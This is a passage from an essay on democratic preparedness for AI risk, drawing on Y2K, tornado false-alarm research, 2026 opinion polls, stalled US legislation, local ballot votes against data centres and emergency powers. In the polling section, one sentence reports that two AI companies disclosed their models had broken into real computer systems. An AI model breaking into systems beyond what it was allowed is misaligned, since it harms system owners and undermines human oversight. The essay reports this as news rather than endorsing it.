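Successful preparation can look like a false alarm too. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated "00" as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on finding and fixing such programs. Very little went wrong at midnight, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

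The economist John Quiggin thought that governments had largely overreacted to the Y2K bug. Countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious failures, and he argued that owners of most systems could have fixed faults as they appeared. Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters relied less on old mainframe computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired.

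Some of the faults that people missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a date error led a hospital computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and staff did not discover the error for months. Quiggin's advice to wait for a fault works only if someone notices the fault.

Engineers knew the date and cause of the year 2000 problem and could test a program by setting the clock forward, yet people still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary. A government that prepared well for AI would find it much harder to prove that it had prevented anything. Healy and Malhotra suggest that one reason voters don't reward preparedness may be that nobody can observe the disaster that would have happened without it.

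### Crying wolf

If false alarms made people ignore later warnings, acting too early would do further harm that the illustration of the two errors left out. Most research on this question concerns the weather, and the results conflict. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes and reported in 2009 that more people died where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false warnings raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

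JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States for a 2019 article and found that the rate of false tornado warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. About three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms, but people believed the warnings were more accurate than that. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter similarly found in 1998 that unnecessary evacuation orders for one hurricane had little influence on whether people in South Carolina left home for the next.

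How officials word a warning may matter more. In an experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015, people followed advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of bad weather. If a danger doesn't arrive, an official who gave it a one-in-ten chance of arriving within five years hasn't been proved wrong, and so keeps more credibility with voters than one who said it was coming.

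Tornado warnings are frequent and easy to obey, while national programmes against AI risks would be rare, expensive and political. They would be more like the US swine flu campaign of 1976, when the government asked healthy people to be vaccinated and some of them became seriously ill. Trust in warnings probably depends on what people lose through a false alarm as well as on whether the danger comes. An unnecessary reporting duty would annoy a few companies and hardly any voters, but a moratorium that delayed medicines because of a danger nobody ever saw could make people distrust the next warning.

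### Worried voters and stalled bills

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll, published on 8 October, in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation.

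In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Some of them may think extinction is unlikely, since someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", and telling a pollster so doesn't require any sacrifice.

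These worries do not look like a sudden cascade. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share holding that view at 63 percent. It was almost the same in October, although Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed in the meantime that their models had broken into real computer systems. A May poll by YouGov (2026) put it at 71 percent. Pollsters word the question differently, so the changes between polls may mean little, but they show no sign of a steep rise. The concern also crosses party lines, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans sharing it in a later YouGov poll.

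Congress has done little about AI. The New York Times reported on 27 September, after more than 20 interviews, that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and policymaking (summarised in Parekh 2026, *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*). In April, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives drafted a bill to require safety tests for AI models, but five months later neither it nor dozens of other proposals had advanced. The chairman of the committee responsible did not expect a vote on AI legislation until 2027. Europe has an AI law but few people to apply it. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 staff, and its scientific panel on the most advanced models had no members until June.

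The research on disasters helps explain why such widespread concern has produced so little action. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, so neither can count on much credit for acting. A senior Democratic aide told Guggenheim in July that the party had no reason to "negotiate with yourselves" over a bill on advanced AI before the next Congress, when it expected to control the House. Voters also doubt that a law would work. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. They may still support preparation, since most people who distrusted government in Gilens and colleagues' survey still put disaster prevention ahead of relief.

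Under-preparation is now the more visible error in Washington. It is less obvious at the state level, where California has already moved from its executive order on jobs to binding laws.

### The votes against data centres

CNBC counted 41 local measures on ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026 that would restrict data centres in some way, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

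These look mostly like ordinary local disputes. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, as they might about any large industrial site. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28 percent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. The people who withdrew their support over $5 a month were probably not worried that data centres were hastening a catastrophe.

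For the towns, the votes could also be a reasonable form of preparation. A data centre is large, expensive and difficult to remove, like the inflexible technologies Collingridge warned about. A town that is unsure about its water supply can refuse one now and still accept one later. But the votes do little to prepare anyone for transformative AI, because no government learns about AI from them or gains a way to test it, and a company that one town turns away can build in another. If nearly every town refused, they would cause a national slowdown that no national legislature had debated.

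The votes would be an overreaction if fear of AI in general led people to reject projects that would have paid local taxes and done little harm. That may have happened in some places. Parekh mentions a New York Times poll in which 61 percent of likely voters opposed building the data centres that power AI, far more opposition than Politico's poll found. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't measure how far opinion has moved. Offering voters a data centre that paid in full for its own power and water would be a better test of their motives. If they still refused, local costs could not be the main reason.

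Politicians may also read more into the results than voters meant. Guggenheim reported in July that Frank Pallone, the highest-ranking Democrat on the House committee that oversees energy, had joined the calls for a freeze on building data centres. People who voted against higher electricity bills were not necessarily asking for a national freeze.

### Should democracies wait to react?

Ball does not regard a slow response as a failure. He told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people are supposed to have an impulse first and the government to respond to it. His claim concerns consent as well as knowledge, since officials who act before the public has formed a view have to guess what it would want, and may settle questions that voters would rather have decided themselves.

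The economist Amartya Sen's work on famine gives this view some support. He observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever suffered a major famine, because the press reports starvation and politicians who ignore it lose elections. But he added that independent India had tolerated chronic malnutrition, which kills people slowly and gets little press coverage. The slow decline in hiring that Leicht expects would be more like malnutrition than famine.

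Eight in ten American voters want the government to keep AI under human control, which may already count as an impulse by Ball's own standard, yet Congress has not reacted. Ball could fairly answer that this is a wish rather than a policy, since the poll doesn't show which laws people would accept or what they would give up for them. But the wish is still enough of a mandate for gathering information and testing models, which would help turn it into a policy.

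A government that has not prepared for an emergency will still act when one comes, using whatever powers it already has, and voters will have less say in how it does so. On 26 March 2020, British ministers used a public health law from 1984 to bring England's first lockdown rules into force before Parliament had seen them. The House of Commons did not approve the rules until 4 May. Most people supported the lockdown, so in one sense ministers were following the public's impulse, but MPs had no chance to amend rules that kept almost everyone at home for more than five weeks.

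American AI policy has already relied on improvised powers. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law, to impose a reporting duty on AI companies because it had no law written for AI. Guggenheim describes the government's handling of Anthropic's Fable model as "ad hoc", and an executive at a software trade association complained to him that there was no established process or organisation for assessing models before release. Even companies that dislike regulation may prefer a known procedure to decisions improvised for each model.

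Taiwan has shown that a democracy can prepare its emergency powers in advance. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, it strengthened its law on infectious diseases and set up a national command centre. It activated its epidemic command in January 2020, before confirming its first case of COVID-19, and recorded fewer than ten deaths that year without a general lockdown. Being an island helped. Some Taiwanese lawyers objected to how the authorities combined travel and health insurance records. Taiwan made these preparations after an epidemic had frightened the public, which fits Ball's description of a government that reacts, but it then maintained them for 16 quiet years.

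Powers that a legislature grants in advance can also be abused, which is why Winter and Bullock do not ask for wider ones. Few voters follow a debate about emergencies that may never happen, so their consent to such a law means little when it passes. A legislature could make up for this by requiring a new vote within, say, 30 days of any use of the powers. People who ignored the law at first would then have a chance to object once it affected them.
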